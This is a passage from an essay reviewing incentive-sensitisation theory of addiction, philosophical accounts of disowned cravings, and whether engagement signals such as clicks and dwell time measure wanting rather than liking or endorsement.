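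Another result counts against treating wanting as the only thing that matters. People's initial ratings of how much they liked alcohol and how much they wanted more of it predicted equally well how often they drank heavily over the decade. Both correlations were 0.19, so each rating accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation between people.

### People with the disorder still enjoy alcohol

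King's group has collected a good deal of evidence that many drinkers still enjoy alcohol, although the theory is easily remembered as saying that addicts no longer enjoy their drug. In *Haven't lost the positive feeling*, King, Vena and colleagues (2022) gave 60 people with alcohol use disorder a placebo, a large dose of alcohol and an even larger dose on different days. Alcohol increased both liking and wanting, and the larger dose was more rewarding. The researchers suggest thinking of the disorder as one in which heightened pleasure persists.

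Because a laboratory is an unusual place to drink, the group also studied people in their everyday lives. In *Real-Time Assessment of Alcohol Reward, Stimulation, and Negative Affect* (2025), 221 people answered questions on their phones during the first three hours of a typical drinking session, and again on a day when they drank something without alcohol. The 120 people with alcohol use disorder had 8.5 drinks on average, compared with 3.7 for the others. Those with the disorder reported that alcohol was stimulating and rewarding through most of the session, whether or not they also had depression.

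Robinson and Berridge don't regard such findings as a problem for their theory, which requires only a widening gap between wanting and liking. They wrote in 1993 that there was little objective evidence that drug pleasure declines. They accept some blame for the confusion, because a figure in the 1993 paper showed liking going down. They drew it that way to accommodate colleagues who believed that people raise their doses because the pleasure has faded. People may also raise their doses because they have become tolerant to a drug's unpleasant effects.

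This reply is fair, and the premise in the argument about engagement does not require a decline in pleasure either. But the reply changes what evidence to look for. If a person can still enjoy a thing while their wanting for it outgrows the enjoyment, asking whether they enjoy it will not reveal the problem. Liking that grows in step with wanting would count against the theory, which is why the uncertain rise in liking in the ten-year study matters.

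Rats can want something they do not like at all. Researchers stimulated the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion and motivation, each time a rat encountered a rod that gave it mildly painful electric shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after a touch or two, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, even though the stimulation does not make things more pleasant and the shocks still hurt. Robinson and Berridge think that wanting without any liking may also occur in a few extreme cases of human addiction. The human studies described here did not find so complete a separation.

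### Who the alcohol studies leave out

Ray, Green and Grodin (2021) point out in *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans*, an editorial published with the ten-year study, that King's drinkers were educated, mostly white and not very ill. Even those who developed the disorder had on average 4.5 of its 11 possible symptoms, and about half had a mild case. People who reach 25 as heavy drinkers without a disorder may also be unusually resilient. Ray and colleagues accept that the study supports incentive sensitisation for some drinkers, but they think it is premature to conclude that pleasure continues to drive drinking in people with severe disorders.

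The study of ordinary evenings is also limited because it admitted only people with no current desire to stop drinking. That is sensible when researchers are asking people to drink, but it excludes the people most likely to disown their cravings. In the ten-year cohort, by contrast, 49 per cent of people with the disorder had sought help or advice about their drinking, or had seriously considered getting help.

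Studies that include dependent drinkers are less consistent. Bujarski and colleagues (2017) gave alcohol to light-to-moderate drinkers, heavy drinkers and people with alcohol dependence, and measured how stimulated they felt and how much they craved more. Feeling stimulated came before craving in the heavy drinkers but not in the dependent drinkers, although the dependent drinkers felt more stimulated. The researchers take this as support for the view that pleasure matters less once people are dependent. Incentive-sensitisation theory can explain the result just as well, because it also predicts that craving separates from the pleasure of the drug. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that enjoyment keeps driving addicted drinkers, but it doesn't show which of the theories that reject this idea is right.

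The brain-imaging study *Brain responses to anticipating and receiving beer* found no difference in response between light, at-risk and dependent drinkers, either when they expected beer or when they got it. Incentive-sensitisation theory predicts a stronger response in dependent drinkers when they expect beer. The participants were about 22 years old on average and not in treatment, so the dependent ones may not have been drinking long enough for sensitisation to develop. The cues were also abstract shapes on a screen, which may provoke a weaker response than a picture of a beer glass. These are reasonable explanations, but the study is still a failure to find what the theory predicts.

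### The trouble with asking people

In the ten-year study, participants rated liking by answering "do you LIKE the effect you are feeling now?" and wanting by answering "would you like MORE of what you consumed, right now?" They marked each answer on a 100-millimetre line. Both questions use the verb "like", which does little to help people keep the two ideas apart. The first question is also about a feeling, while the second is about a drink.

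A more serious difficulty is that "would you like more" prompts people to report a considered desire. A person might feel a strong pull towards another drink but mark the line low because she has work the next day. Another might feel no particular pull but mark it high because the evening is going well. Incentive-sensitisation theory makes a prediction about the pull, not about either judgement.

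The theory is mainly about wanting that cues trigger, often before the person has had any of the drug, but King's participants rated their wanting after drinking. They drank from a lidded cup in a room without a bar, and were not told what the cup contained. This is a good way to isolate what alcohol does in the body, but it removes many of the cues that the theory is about. Wanting might have grown more with those cues present.

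Ratings of wanting and liking also tend to move together. *Using Mobile Technology to Study Episodes of Alcohol Self-Administration in Daily Life*, a review of phone-based studies, reports that both rise during real-world heavy drinking. In *Ketamine can reduce harmful drinking by pharmacologically rewriting drinking memories*, researchers tried to weaken people's learned associations with beer by combining a reminder of drinking with a dose of the anaesthetic ketamine. Nine days after the first session, both the urge to drink a beer and enjoyment of it had fallen. The urge to have more fell further (effect size 0.22) than actual enjoyment did (0.09). These results are compatible with wanting and liking being two processes that usually work together, but also with people answering several questions based on one general opinion of beer.

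Koranyi, Grigutsch and colleagues developed a way to measure wanting without asking people about it. They adapted the implicit association test, which infers an attitude from how quickly someone sorts words or pictures. In 2019 they reported implicit wanting without implicit liking in smokers. Robinson and Berridge count this as confirmation that wanting and liking separate in addiction. But a smoker may be quick to link cigarettes with wanting because she knows she wants them, so the test isn't fully independent of self-knowledge.

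The best evidence that people can report wanting and liking separately comes from Parkinson's disease. Some patients take far more L-dopa, a medication that raises dopamine, than their doctors prescribe, and visit several neurologists to get it. A brain-scanning study found that the amount of dopamine the drug released in these patients correlated with how much they said they wanted it, but not with how much they said they liked it. If both answers had reflected the same feeling, both should have correlated with the dopamine release.

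### Does craving lead to use?

Robinson and Berridge cite a recent meta-analysis in which each one-unit increase in measures of cues and craving was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. They are replying to some critics who doubt that craving matters much, since people also relapse without it. For someone with a 20 per cent chance of using, doubling the odds would raise that chance to about 33 per cent. "One unit" means something different on each scale, so the figure is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

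*Predictive Validity, Diagnostic Accuracy and Test-Retest Reliability* reports a similar pattern over six months in a survey of high-risk drinkers. Those with strong urges to drink went on to score 0.77 points higher than those with no urges on a measure of consumption, where the average score was 4.7. The difference was 0.56 for those with extremely strong urges, though very few people reported them. The differences shrank when the researchers allowed for age, sex and how hazardous people's drinking already was.

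So craving predicts use, but almost any theory would lead us to expect that. A person who craves a drink because they like the taste will also drink. To support incentive sensitisation specifically, a study has to show that craving predicts use beyond what liking predicts, and neither of these results shows that.

Robinson and Berridge explain relapse without craving by unconscious wanting. The experiment in which cocaine users kept pressing a button they believed was worthless makes this explanation credible. But unconscious wanting also allows the theory to fit relapse both with and without craving, so relapse alone is weak evidence for the theory.

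### Relief from distress

The main rival theory is that people with addictions take drugs to stop feeling bad. On this account, the brain responds to a drug's pleasure with an unpleasant process, to restore balance. With repeated use, this process gets stronger and lasts longer, until the person takes the drug mostly to escape it. George Koob, the theory's best-known defender, attributes the distress partly to a stress chemical called corticotropin-releasing factor. His version is often called the allostasis theory.

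Withdrawal from opioids or alcohol can be terrible, and people do take drugs to end it. The theory would also explain why scans show reduced dopamine responses in addiction, and why studies have found a weaker response to alcohol in the nucleus accumbens of heavy drinkers than in that of light drinkers. If the reward system has become less responsive, ordinary life will feel flat and the drug will mainly offer relief.

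Robinson and Berridge object that if distress drove addiction, removing the distress should end the addiction, and often it doesn't. One study followed cocaine users through 28 days of abstinence and found only modest, short-lived withdrawal symptoms, yet cocaine users relapse. They add that the stress chemical can make rats pursue rewards more without upsetting them, since the rats seek out the stimulation that produces its effects. They also think withdrawal can increase wanting directly. A heroin user in withdrawal may look for heroin both to feel better and because its cues have become more attractive.

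King's evidence supports them here. In the phone study, alcohol relieved bad moods, but less than it increased pleasure, and no more for people with alcohol use disorder or depression than for anyone else. Patients' own explanations are consistent with this. *Drinking motives among patients with alcohol use disorder* followed people before and after a twelve-week treatment. At every point over two years, they gave enhancement, meaning drinking to feel good, as their most common motive, ahead of social reasons and coping. Coping still went with heavier drinking and more severe problems, so relief is part of the explanation for some patients. The objection from Ray and colleagues also stands, because relief might become the main motive only in cases more severe than most of King's.

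### Habit and weakened control

Habit theories hold that drug-taking becomes automatic. In 1935, the psychologist Edwin Guthrie described telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Guthrie had always lit up after eating, and finishing the apple had triggered the habit.

Modern versions of the habit theory are based on experiments in which animals keep working for a reward after it has lost its value, and on evidence that control shifts to the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in well-practised movements. Robinson and Berridge answer that strong wanting could also make an animal persist, and that this region contributes to wanting as well. In people with cocaine addiction, greater dopamine release there in response to cues is associated with stronger craving. Robinson and Berridge also doubt that habit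 can explain how people with addiction obtain drugs, because raising money, finding a seller and negotiating a price involve new problems that a fixed routine can't solve.

This last point seems to rule out habit as a complete theory of drug addiction. It applies less to behaviour that takes no ingenuity, such as opening an app, and a good deal of phone use could be much like Guthrie's cigarette.

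A different theory attributes addiction to impaired self-control. Repeated drug use, or a problem that existed before it, may impair the parts of the frontal cortex that restrain impulses. Robinson and Berridge have accepted most of this since 2000. Sign-trackers, the rats that are drawn to a cue itself, also have poorer control of their attention. Robinson and Berridge still consider the urge the more basic problem, because without one there would be nothing to restrain. But a strong urge and weak restraint have the same effect on behaviour, so it is impossible to tell from a record of what someone did which was responsible.

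### Choosing a drug when life is bad

Some theorists deny that addiction is compulsive. People with addictions cut down when the price goes up, hold off when somebody is watching, and often quit for good when they get a job or a family. On this view, taking the drug is an ordinary choice, which people make because their alternatives are poor or because they feel wretched. The psychologist Lee Hogarth takes this position in a 2020 paper whose title attributes addiction to "excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect". Robinson and Berridge cite his argument against habit theory approvingly, although they explain addiction differently.

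Experiments with stress provide some of the best evidence that bad feelings can push people towards alcohol. *Brief Negative Affect Focused Functional Imagery Training Abolishes Stress-Induced Alcohol Choice* had about sixty students who drank at hazardous levels choose between pictures, some of which showed alcohol. Under stress, the control group chose alcohol more often. Students who had just practised a brief mental-imagery exercise for coping with bad moods did not, although stress had worsened their mood just as much. A short exercise can therefore weaken the link between bad moods and choosing alcohol. However, the participants were only choosing pictures, and most of them presumably weren't addicted. Incentive-sensitisation theory also predicts that stress would increase alcohol choices, because it holds that stress makes cues more attractive.

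In response to the claim that addiction is choice, Robinson and Berridge distinguish two kinds of compulsion. Aristotle's example of the first was a wind that carries a person off whatever he does, and they agree that addiction isn't like that. They think it is closer to starvation, a compulsion that "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". A starving person still responds to threats and prices, and can refuse food once or several times. But he thinks about food constantly, and few people could refuse it every time.

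The hunger analogy describes well what many people with addictions report, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a choice theorist can say that the starving person has an excellent reason to eat. Robinson and Berridge need a case in which the pull is as strong as hunger but the person has no comparable reason to give in, such as a user who expects little pleasure, is not in withdrawal, sincerely wants to quit and relapses anyway. They say that such people exist, and clinicians would probably agree, but the studies described here don't establish how common they are.

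These theories aren't exclusive, and the same person may drink from craving one day and from misery another. The difference matters for engagement signals. Someone who keeps talking to a chatbot because it relieves loneliness gets something from the conversation and may be glad of it, but they may get very little from an equally long conversation if a cue has merely triggered wanting.

### Gambling and other behaviour without drugs

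Robinson and Berridge extend their theory to behavioural addictions, but they give much better evidence for some parts of the extension than for others.

The most direct evidence is again from Parkinson's disease. Patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Among those who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, up to 45 per cent may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating, pursuit of sex or pornography, or internet use. Because the change in dopamine stimulation comes before the compulsive behaviour, this is good evidence that dopamine can make people pursue things other than drugs to a harmful degree. But the change is caused by a medicine, so it doesn't show that gambling or browsing can sensitise the dopamine system without one.

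Researchers have studied people who gamble compulsively and take no such medicine. Linnet (2014), in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, reviews several scanning studies. In one, 15 people with gambling disorder had a stronger response than 16 others when they expected to win money at a card game. In another, with 12 people in each group, those with the disorder had a weaker response when they won. Linnet concludes that the pattern matches increased wanting and decreased liking.

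The claim about wanting is reasonable, though the samples are small. The claim about liking is flawed because Linnet treats the response of the brain's dopamine system to a win as a measure of liking, while Robinson and Berridge's central claim is that dopamine does not produce liking. If they are right, a weak dopamine response to a win is little evidence of how much the gambler enjoyed it. The first of the two studies also found no difference between the groups when the outcome arrived. To learn whether gamblers' wanting has outgrown their liking, researchers would have to measure their pleasure another way, such as by asking them.

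Robinson and Berridge report similar scans of people who binge eat or seek treatment for compulsive pornography use, whose brains react unusually strongly to pictures of food or sex. These comparisons show that the groups differ at one moment, but they don't show whether the behaviour sensitised people or whether people who already reacted strongly were more likely to take it up. Finding out would require a study that tests the same people repeatedly, like King's.

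Uncertain rewards may be one way a behaviour can sensitise someone without a drug. Rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by food half the time than to one that always is. Repeated exposure to uncertain cues also makes rats respond more strongly to amphetamine afterwards, much as earlier doses of the drug would. Robinson and Berridge think this may be especially relevant to gambling, where a win is never certain.

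A social media feed is also unpredictable, and people use it in short bouts with pauses between them, which is the pattern of cocaine use that sensitises rats most. These similarities suggest that feeds might sensitise people too, but this is only an analogy. Robinson and Berridge's review discusses gambling, food and sex, and reports compulsive internet use only in patients on dopamine medication. It offers no evidence that ordinary use of a feed or a chatbot sensitises anyone. The student who was still scrolling at midnight may have had a strong urge that evening without any lasting change in her brain. To find out whether her wanting was growing, researchers would have to ask her about both wanting and liking over weeks of use, as one trial has done with conversational AI.

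## When a craving counts as disowned

Even if researchers followed the student for months and found that her wanting had outgrown her liking, they wouldn't know whether she disowned the wanting, because she might not mind it. The argument's second premise, that people often disown wanting of this kind, is about a person's attitude to her own desire, which ratings of pleasure don't measure. Much of the philosophical discussion of this attitude starts from an example by Harry Frankfurt.

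### The unwilling addict

Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" describes a drug addict who hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. Both are first-order desires, meaning desires to do or not to do something. He would also rather not want the drug, and this is a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have.

Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a therapist who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving because he thinks it would help him understand them, but who doesn't want to take the drug. The unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to determine what he does. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action. Someone who wants a particular desire to be his will has a second-order volition.

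In Frankfurt's terms, a person endorses the desire that moves them when they have a second-order volition in favour of it, and a craving is disowned when it moves them despite a second-order volition against it.

Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who has the same craving and is just as unable to stop, but is glad to be moved by it. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017), a defence of Frankfurt's position, holds that both addicts lack control over their actions but differ in how far the actions express their selves. So losing control of a craving isn't enough to make it disowned. A third addict, the "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, so he neither endorses nor disowns his craving.

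### Four strong wants

Whether a craving counts as disowned doesn't depend on whether the addict enjoys the drug. A strong craving can occur with or without liking, and with or without endorsement, which gives four combinations.

A woman comes home hungry, smells the stew her partner is cooking and can think of little else until she eats. The stew is as good as it smells, so she likes what she wanted. She also endorses wanting it, since she would refuse if someone offered to make her indifferent to the smell.

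A smoker enjoys every cigarette as much as she expects to, but she has a bad cough and wants to quit. The sight of the packet makes her want a cigarette, and she would prefer that it didn't. People like her may be common. In the ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder still liked the effects of alcohol, and about half of them had sought help or seriously considered it.

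A man is tiling his bathroom. The work is tedious and hurts his knees, yet whenever he passes the half-finished wall he feels pulled to add another row. He doesn't like the work, but he endorses the pull, because without it the wall would stay half-finished for a year. This case is less certain than the others, because a considered desire for a finished bathroom might explain his persistence without any incentive salience, and he may enjoy completing each row. The experiments on incentive salience mostly used food and drugs, so they provide little evidence about whether chores can have the same pull.

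Finally, a sensitised addict gets little pleasure from the drug and wants to stop, but relapses when he sees a pipe. He neither likes the drug nor endorses wanting it, though such extreme cases may be rare.

A gap between wanting and liking is neither necessary nor sufficient for disowning a craving. The smoker disowns hers although cigarettes rank as high among her pleasures as among her temptations, and the tiler endorses his despite a wide gap. The argument's second premise therefore needs separate evidence about what people want to be moved by.

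### Between compulsion and choice

A gap between wanting and liking could still make a person more likely to disown a craving. *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) gives the best reason to think that sensitised wanting is especially likely to be disowned. The paper, co-written by the philosopher Richard Holton, rejects both of the usual accounts of addiction.

Holton and Berridge argue that addiction is not pure compulsion. William James quoted a drinker who said he would walk through cannon fire to reach a keg of rum, but they reply that real addicts go round the cannon or wait for a lull. Anaesthetists and airline pilots who must pass random drug tests to keep their jobs are remarkably good at quitting.

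Holton and Berridge argue against the other picture, in which people with addictions take drugs by ordinary choice, perhaps because they dread withdrawal or misjudged what addiction would be like. If that were right, people who have come through withdrawal should be the least likely to take the drug again, because withdrawal is over and they know what addiction involves. But they are much more likely to take drugs than people who never started. This comparison is weaker than it looks, since people who became addicted may also differ in temperament and circumstances from people who never tried the drug. The fact that relapse typically follows a cue is better evidence for Holton and Berridge's view.

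They explain addiction as a fault in the way the brain forms desires. Suppose an animal samples many foods. It could form beliefs about which are good and then want those foods because of its beliefs. But it could also skip the beliefs, and adjust its desire for each food directly according to how good the latest sample was. To do this, it only has to keep a running average:

new average = old average + (value of latest sample − old average) / number of samples so far, including the latest

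If an animal's first five strawberries averaged 4 on some scale of goodness and the sixth scores 10, the average rises by (10 − 4)/6 = 1, to 5, and the animal's desire for strawberries rises with it. This desire is a lasting readiness to want strawberries when it encounters them, so the animal may feel nothing between encounters.

Holton and Berridge propose that dopamine carries the correction, the amount by which the desire should change. An addictive drug increases dopamine artificially, which has the same effect as a false correction. Suppose someone's desire for a drug stands at 4 after five doses worth 4 each, and that from then on the drug adds 3 to every correction. The sixth dose is also worth 4, so the true correction is zero, but the desire rises to 7. After the seventh, the true correction lowers the desire by (7 − 4)/7, or about 0.4, but the drug adds 3, bringing it to about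 9.6. The desire has more than doubled, although each dose is still worth 4.

Holton and Berridge say they aren't committed to the details of the model. The important feature is that the person's beliefs about the drug play no part in it. They call the result an intrinsic desire, because the person wants the drug itself rather than as a means to pleasure. They contrast it with a wish to visit St Petersburg, which fades if the traveller comes to think the city too Western to be worth the trip. A craving typically doesn't fade when the person decides the drug is harmful or no longer pleasant.

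Cravings also lead to action more directly than most desires do. People usually weigh their desires against each other before acting, but Holton and Berridge think a craving works more like an intention, which a person carries out unless something stops her. Resisting a craving takes self-control, which requires effort and weakens under stress or fatigue. They think this explains why addicts often say that something has captured them.

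Giving in to a craving is also poor evidence of endorsing it, because two people may disown the same craving equally and only one of them may relapse. By Holton and Berridge's account, whether someone resists depends partly on her age, because self-control keeps developing into the mid-twenties, and on techniques such as deciding in advance and refusing to reopen the question. It also depends on whether one more dose would have immediate and certain harmful consequences, as it would for the pilots, and on whether she believes that resisting can work.

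This account explains well why a craving can persist after a person has judged against it, but not why she judges against it. An appetite for dinner may be just as unresponsive to argument, and few people object to having one. People usually object to a craving because it harms their health, finances or relationships, so we should expect them to disown strong wants more often when those wants do more harm. Holton and Berridge use the same mechanism to explain why taking one peanut at a party leads to taking many more, and hardly anyone wants to be rid of that desire.

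They also cautiously extend the account to gambling, shopping, sex and the internet. As far as they know, these activities don't short-circuit the dopamine system as drugs do, so the desire must have begun with something pleasant or otherwise beneficial. But once established, it weakens very slowly, even if the person stops liking the activity. A person could endorse such a desire for years and disown it only when the pleasure has gone or the harm has grown.

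### Four kinds of utility

Economists have their own vocabulary for the ways in which choice and pleasure can separate. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish four things that "utility" can mean:

- Decision utility is the weight that an outcome has in a choice. Economists infer it from what people choose.
- Predicted utility is how much a person expects to enjoy the outcome.
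- Experienced utility is how pleasant the outcome is while it lasts.
- Remembered utility is how pleasant it seems afterwards.

Their example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The two have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. The fault is in his memory and prediction, and if he could remember the shock, he would presumably choose the safe toaster.

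Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, argue that people can choose badly even when they correctly predict how much they will enjoy the result. Wanting is a form of decision utility, and on their account a cue can raise it above both what a person expects to enjoy and what she does enjoy. They call such a choice irrational. Someone who orders a dish expecting to love it and then hates it has made a mistake, but not an irrational choice in their sense.

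They support this partly with cases of people who had electrodes in their brains. In the 1960s, Robert Heath's research group implanted electrodes in a young man known as B-19, who voraciously pressed the button that activated his electrode and protested when the researchers took it away. In a later case, a woman used her electrode throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety, and extreme thirst. Berridge and Aldridge think the electrodes produced wanting with little or no pleasure.

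B-19 is a doubtful example, because Heath reported that the electrode caused "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth". Berridge and Aldridge answer that Heath never quotes B-19 calling the sensation pleasurable. They admit that the records are sparse and crude. They also admit that the electrodes may have given the patients false expectations of pleasure, which would have raised predicted utility too.

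The rats that worked harder for sugar after amphetamine provide better evidence. Their extra effort came and went with the cue while the drug stayed in their brains, so the drug doesn't seem to have raised their general expectations. But the cue may have briefly made them expect unusually good sugar. Berridge and Aldridge concede that behaviour can't rule this out, so they rely on the recordings in which amphetamine shifted neurons' firing towards the second cue. They call this evidence "not quite a final proof", which seems right.

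Even if Berridge and Aldridge are right that decision utility can exceed predicted, experienced and remembered utility, that excess is not the same as disowning. For the smoker, all four utilities are high and consistent with one another. She expects to enjoy the cigarette, enjoys it, remembers enjoying it and chooses it accordingly, so her choice is rational by their definition. The tiler works harder than his enjoyment would justify, but their definition doesn't apply to him because it covers only decisions made on hedonic grounds, and he isn't working for enjoyment.

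Berridge and Aldridge describe a disowned craving in a recovering addict who may "sincerely want in every cognitive way to remain abstinent" but relapses after encountering a cue. The craving is disowned because he sincerely wishes to abstain, and that wish isn't one of the four utilities.

### When the verdict is the mistake

Endorsement may not settle what a person really wants. A second-order volition is itself a desire, and in 1975 Gary Watson asked why it should represent the person any better than the desires it is about. If it needs approval from a third-order desire, the same question arises again. Frankfurt later answered that a person can stop at the level where she is wholehearted, meaning that she has no wish to change her attitude. This ends the regress, although a wholehearted person can still be wrong.

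People can be wrong about an experience because they often judge it after it has ended, and so rely on remembered utility. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study at a Toronto hospital in which patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later judgements correlated strongly (0.67) with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments, but hardly at all (0.03) with the length of the procedure, although that varied a great deal. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. Those patients had additional mild discomfort but remembered the procedure more favourably.

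If people remember a late evening in the same way, the student's judgment at breakfast may reflect the last dull half-hour much more than the clips that made her laugh. This is a guess, because the studies used medical procedures and short films. Remembering the evening this way also wouldn't affect her regret about lost sleep, since she can be right about that whatever she remembers of the clips.

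Nomy Arpaly raises a deeper objection. In her example, Emily has always believed she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Once in the programme, she becomes restless and sad because the research doesn't use her talents and the people who thrive there are very unlike her. She notices these things but leaves them out when she deliberates. One day she quits on impulse and condemns herself as lazy and irrational. Arpaly thinks Emily acted more rationally than she would have by following her own best judgement. Emily disowns the desire to leave, yet it seems to fit her better than her judgement that she should stay.

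Scanlon, another philosopher, describes a view that would explain this. On this view, a desire may be truly part of a person because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, whether or not she freely adopted it. Emily's wish to leave is connected to much else that she cares about. Drug cravings seem different, at least if Park is right in *Does Addiction Have A Subject?* (2021) that, on incentive-salience theory, a craving shows how potent the drug is but little about the person's character. Park overstates the point, because some people are more vulnerable to sensitisation than others, but such a vulnerability is still very different from something a person values.

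Holton and Berridge's account suggests a way to tell Emily's desire from the smoker's. If the programme changed to suit Emily's talents, her wish to leave would probably fade. Her desire responds to facts about the programme, so it may reflect something she missed when deliberating. The smoker's craving would persist even if she learned that cigarettes were worse for her than she had thought. A verdict against a desire therefore deserves more trust when the desire wouldn't change with the facts. This test isn't conclusive, since some desires that don't respond to facts are harmless or valuable. For example, a parent's love for a child may survive almost any discovery about the child.

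People's verdicts can also change from hour to hour. Philosophy Now's *Addicts Mythmakers and Philosophers* describes how someone who has resolved not to drink can temporarily come to think that a drink would be all right. Such changes of belief are central to Levy's explanation, in *Addiction*, of why abstinent addicts lapse. If he is right, many people endorse the drink while they pour it and disown it only before and after. The usual response is to prioritize the person's standing preference, the one she returns to when the cue has gone. That is reasonable for an addict who has tried and failed for years to quit, but less obviously right for someone who decides every Monday to give up cake and enjoys it without regret every Saturday.

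### Which of the four people are better off?

Whether a disowned craving is bad for someone depends on what makes a life go well. A hedonist thinks that only pleasure and the absence of pain do. On a simple desire-satisfaction theory, people are better off when they get what they want, and more so when they want it strongly. A reflective-endorsement theory counts only the satisfaction of desires that the person approves of having. For each of the four people, the theories give these verdicts on getting what they want, leaving aside later effects such as illness or a finished bathroom:

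| Person | Hedonist | Simple desire satisfaction | Reflective endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman eating stew (liked, endorsed) | Good | Good | Good |
| Smoker (liked, disowned) | Good | Good | Not good |
| Tiler (unliked, endorsed) | Not good | Good | Good |
| Sensitised addict (unliked, disowned) | Not good | Good | Not good |

The simple desire theory is hard to believe when applied to addiction. In 1984, Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes people wake each morning with an overwhelming desire for another injection, which they can always have. On the simple theory, getting someone addicted would improve their life, because they would have a strong desire every day and satisfy it. Most desire theorists therefore count only some desires, such as those a person would still have if fully informed, or her preferences about her life as a whole. Someone who counts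 only considered desires can agree that getting the drug does not make the addict better off.

The hedonist and the endorsement theorist agree about the addict but disagree about the smoker and the tiler. A hedonist may still advise the smoker to quit because lung disease is painful, but he does not count her second-order volition as a further reason. Kahneman and colleagues also measure utility by pleasure, but they apply their analysis only where a separate value judgement has made pleasure a relevant standard. The endorsement theorist gives the smoker's pleasure no weight at all, which seems too severe. Endorsement theory can also give the wrong answer when people misjudge their own desires, since it implies that leaving chemistry would not benefit Emily for as long as she condemned her desire to leave.

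## What clicks, dwell time and continued conversation measure

The woman eating stew, the smoker, the tiler and the sensitised addict differ in what they enjoy and what they approve of, but all four pursue what they want. Logs of their behaviour would look much the same, and a developer who trains on engagement signals has only those logs. The argument's third premise is that clicks, dwell time and continued conversation track wanting more closely than they track liking or endorsement. This could be true of some signals and false of others, because people produce them at different moments and with different information.

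### Clicks

At 11:40 p.m. the student sees a still image of a dog on a skateboard, captioned "wait for it", and taps. She hasn't seen the clip yet, so she can't be tapping because she enjoys it. She has only the image, the caption and her memory of similar clips. The image is a cue, and wanting alone, without liking, can lead someone to tap on a cue.

Taps have other causes too. She may tap a clip because she expects it to be funny, or open a link to tomorrow's reading because she needs it. Her thumb may slip, or she may tap whatever is at the top of the screen. Her past enjoyment also influences her taps, because she learned what to expect from such images by watching the clips behind them. If wanting and liking usually rise and fall together, as Rolls thinks, clicks will usually be a fair guide to what people enjoy, even though people click before they watch.

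In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), the economists Bernheim and Rangel model when such a guide fails. Their *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) explains the model without the mathematics. Bernheim and Rangel start from Berridge and Robinson's distinction and argue that the brain has a fast mechanism for forecasting how much pleasure an option will bring. For ordinary goods, experience keeps the forecast roughly accurate. Addictive drugs act on the mechanism directly, so their cues come to produce a forecast far above the pleasure that follows, and the person feels this as craving. He can override the forecast by thinking but can't correct it.

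In the model, a person is in one of two modes. In the cold mode he picks the option he prefers, resisting an impulse if necessary. In the hot mode he takes the drug regardless of what he prefers. The chance of entering the hot mode depends on his past use, chance encounters with cues, and lifestyle choices, such as whether to spend the evening in a bar or at home. In Bernheim and Rangel's simulations, there are 51 addictive states, and each week of use has a 5 per cent chance of moving him up one state. Higher states make the hot mode more likely.

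Since the hot mode always ends in use, the chance that he takes the drug on a given occasion is

chance of use = h + (1 − h) × c

where h is the chance that he is in the hot mode and c is the chance that he would choose the drug in the cold mode. If h is 0.3 and c is 0.2, he takes it on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44 per cent of occasions. Another man who never enters the hot mode, but prefers the drug 44 per cent of the time, leaves exactly the same record. Choice reveals the second man's preferences but exaggerates the first man's taste for the drug, and nothing in the record shows which man is which.

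Bernheim and Rangel tell such people apart by what they do in advance. People with addictions check into locked clinics because they expect cravings and want to limit how they can respond. Some take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them sick if they drink alcohol. Someone who always chose what he preferred would have no reason to pay to lose an option. In 2000, 70 per cent of current smokers wanted to stop completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7 per cent lasted more than three months. Someone looking only at sales figures would conclude that most of these people preferred to smoke.

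Bernheim and Rangel describe craving as a mistaken forecast of pleasure, whereas Berridge and Aldridge think that wanting can exceed even a correct forecast. On both accounts, the person pursues the reward more than its pleasure would justify, so a click log would look much the same. Applying Bernheim and Rangel's model to clicks is a bigger problem, because the distortion in their model comes from a drug's direct effect on dopamine, and they mention internet use only among activities whose addictiveness experts debate. Their model therefore explains how clicks could stop revealing preferences, but it isn't evidence that they do.

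It also gives no reason to distrust a click just because it was quick. Bernheim and Rangel point out that gut reactions often lead to good choices, and that people whose fast forecasting mechanism is damaged struggle with simple decisions. For example, the student might tap her sister's name faster than anything else on the screen.

### Dwell time

Dwell time measures how long the student watches after tapping. She can now judge the clip itself and leave at any time, so dwell time is more likely than a click to reflect whether she likes it. If she leaves at once, the clip probably wasn't what she hoped for.

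But staying has many causes. "Wait for it" keeps her watching to find out what happens, whether or not she enjoys the waiting. A badly written post takes longer to read than a clear one. She may have put the phone down while she brushes her teeth. A joke that she gets in two seconds may please her more than a quarrel that keeps her for forty seconds. Wanting also continues after the clip starts, because each moment can be a cue for the next.

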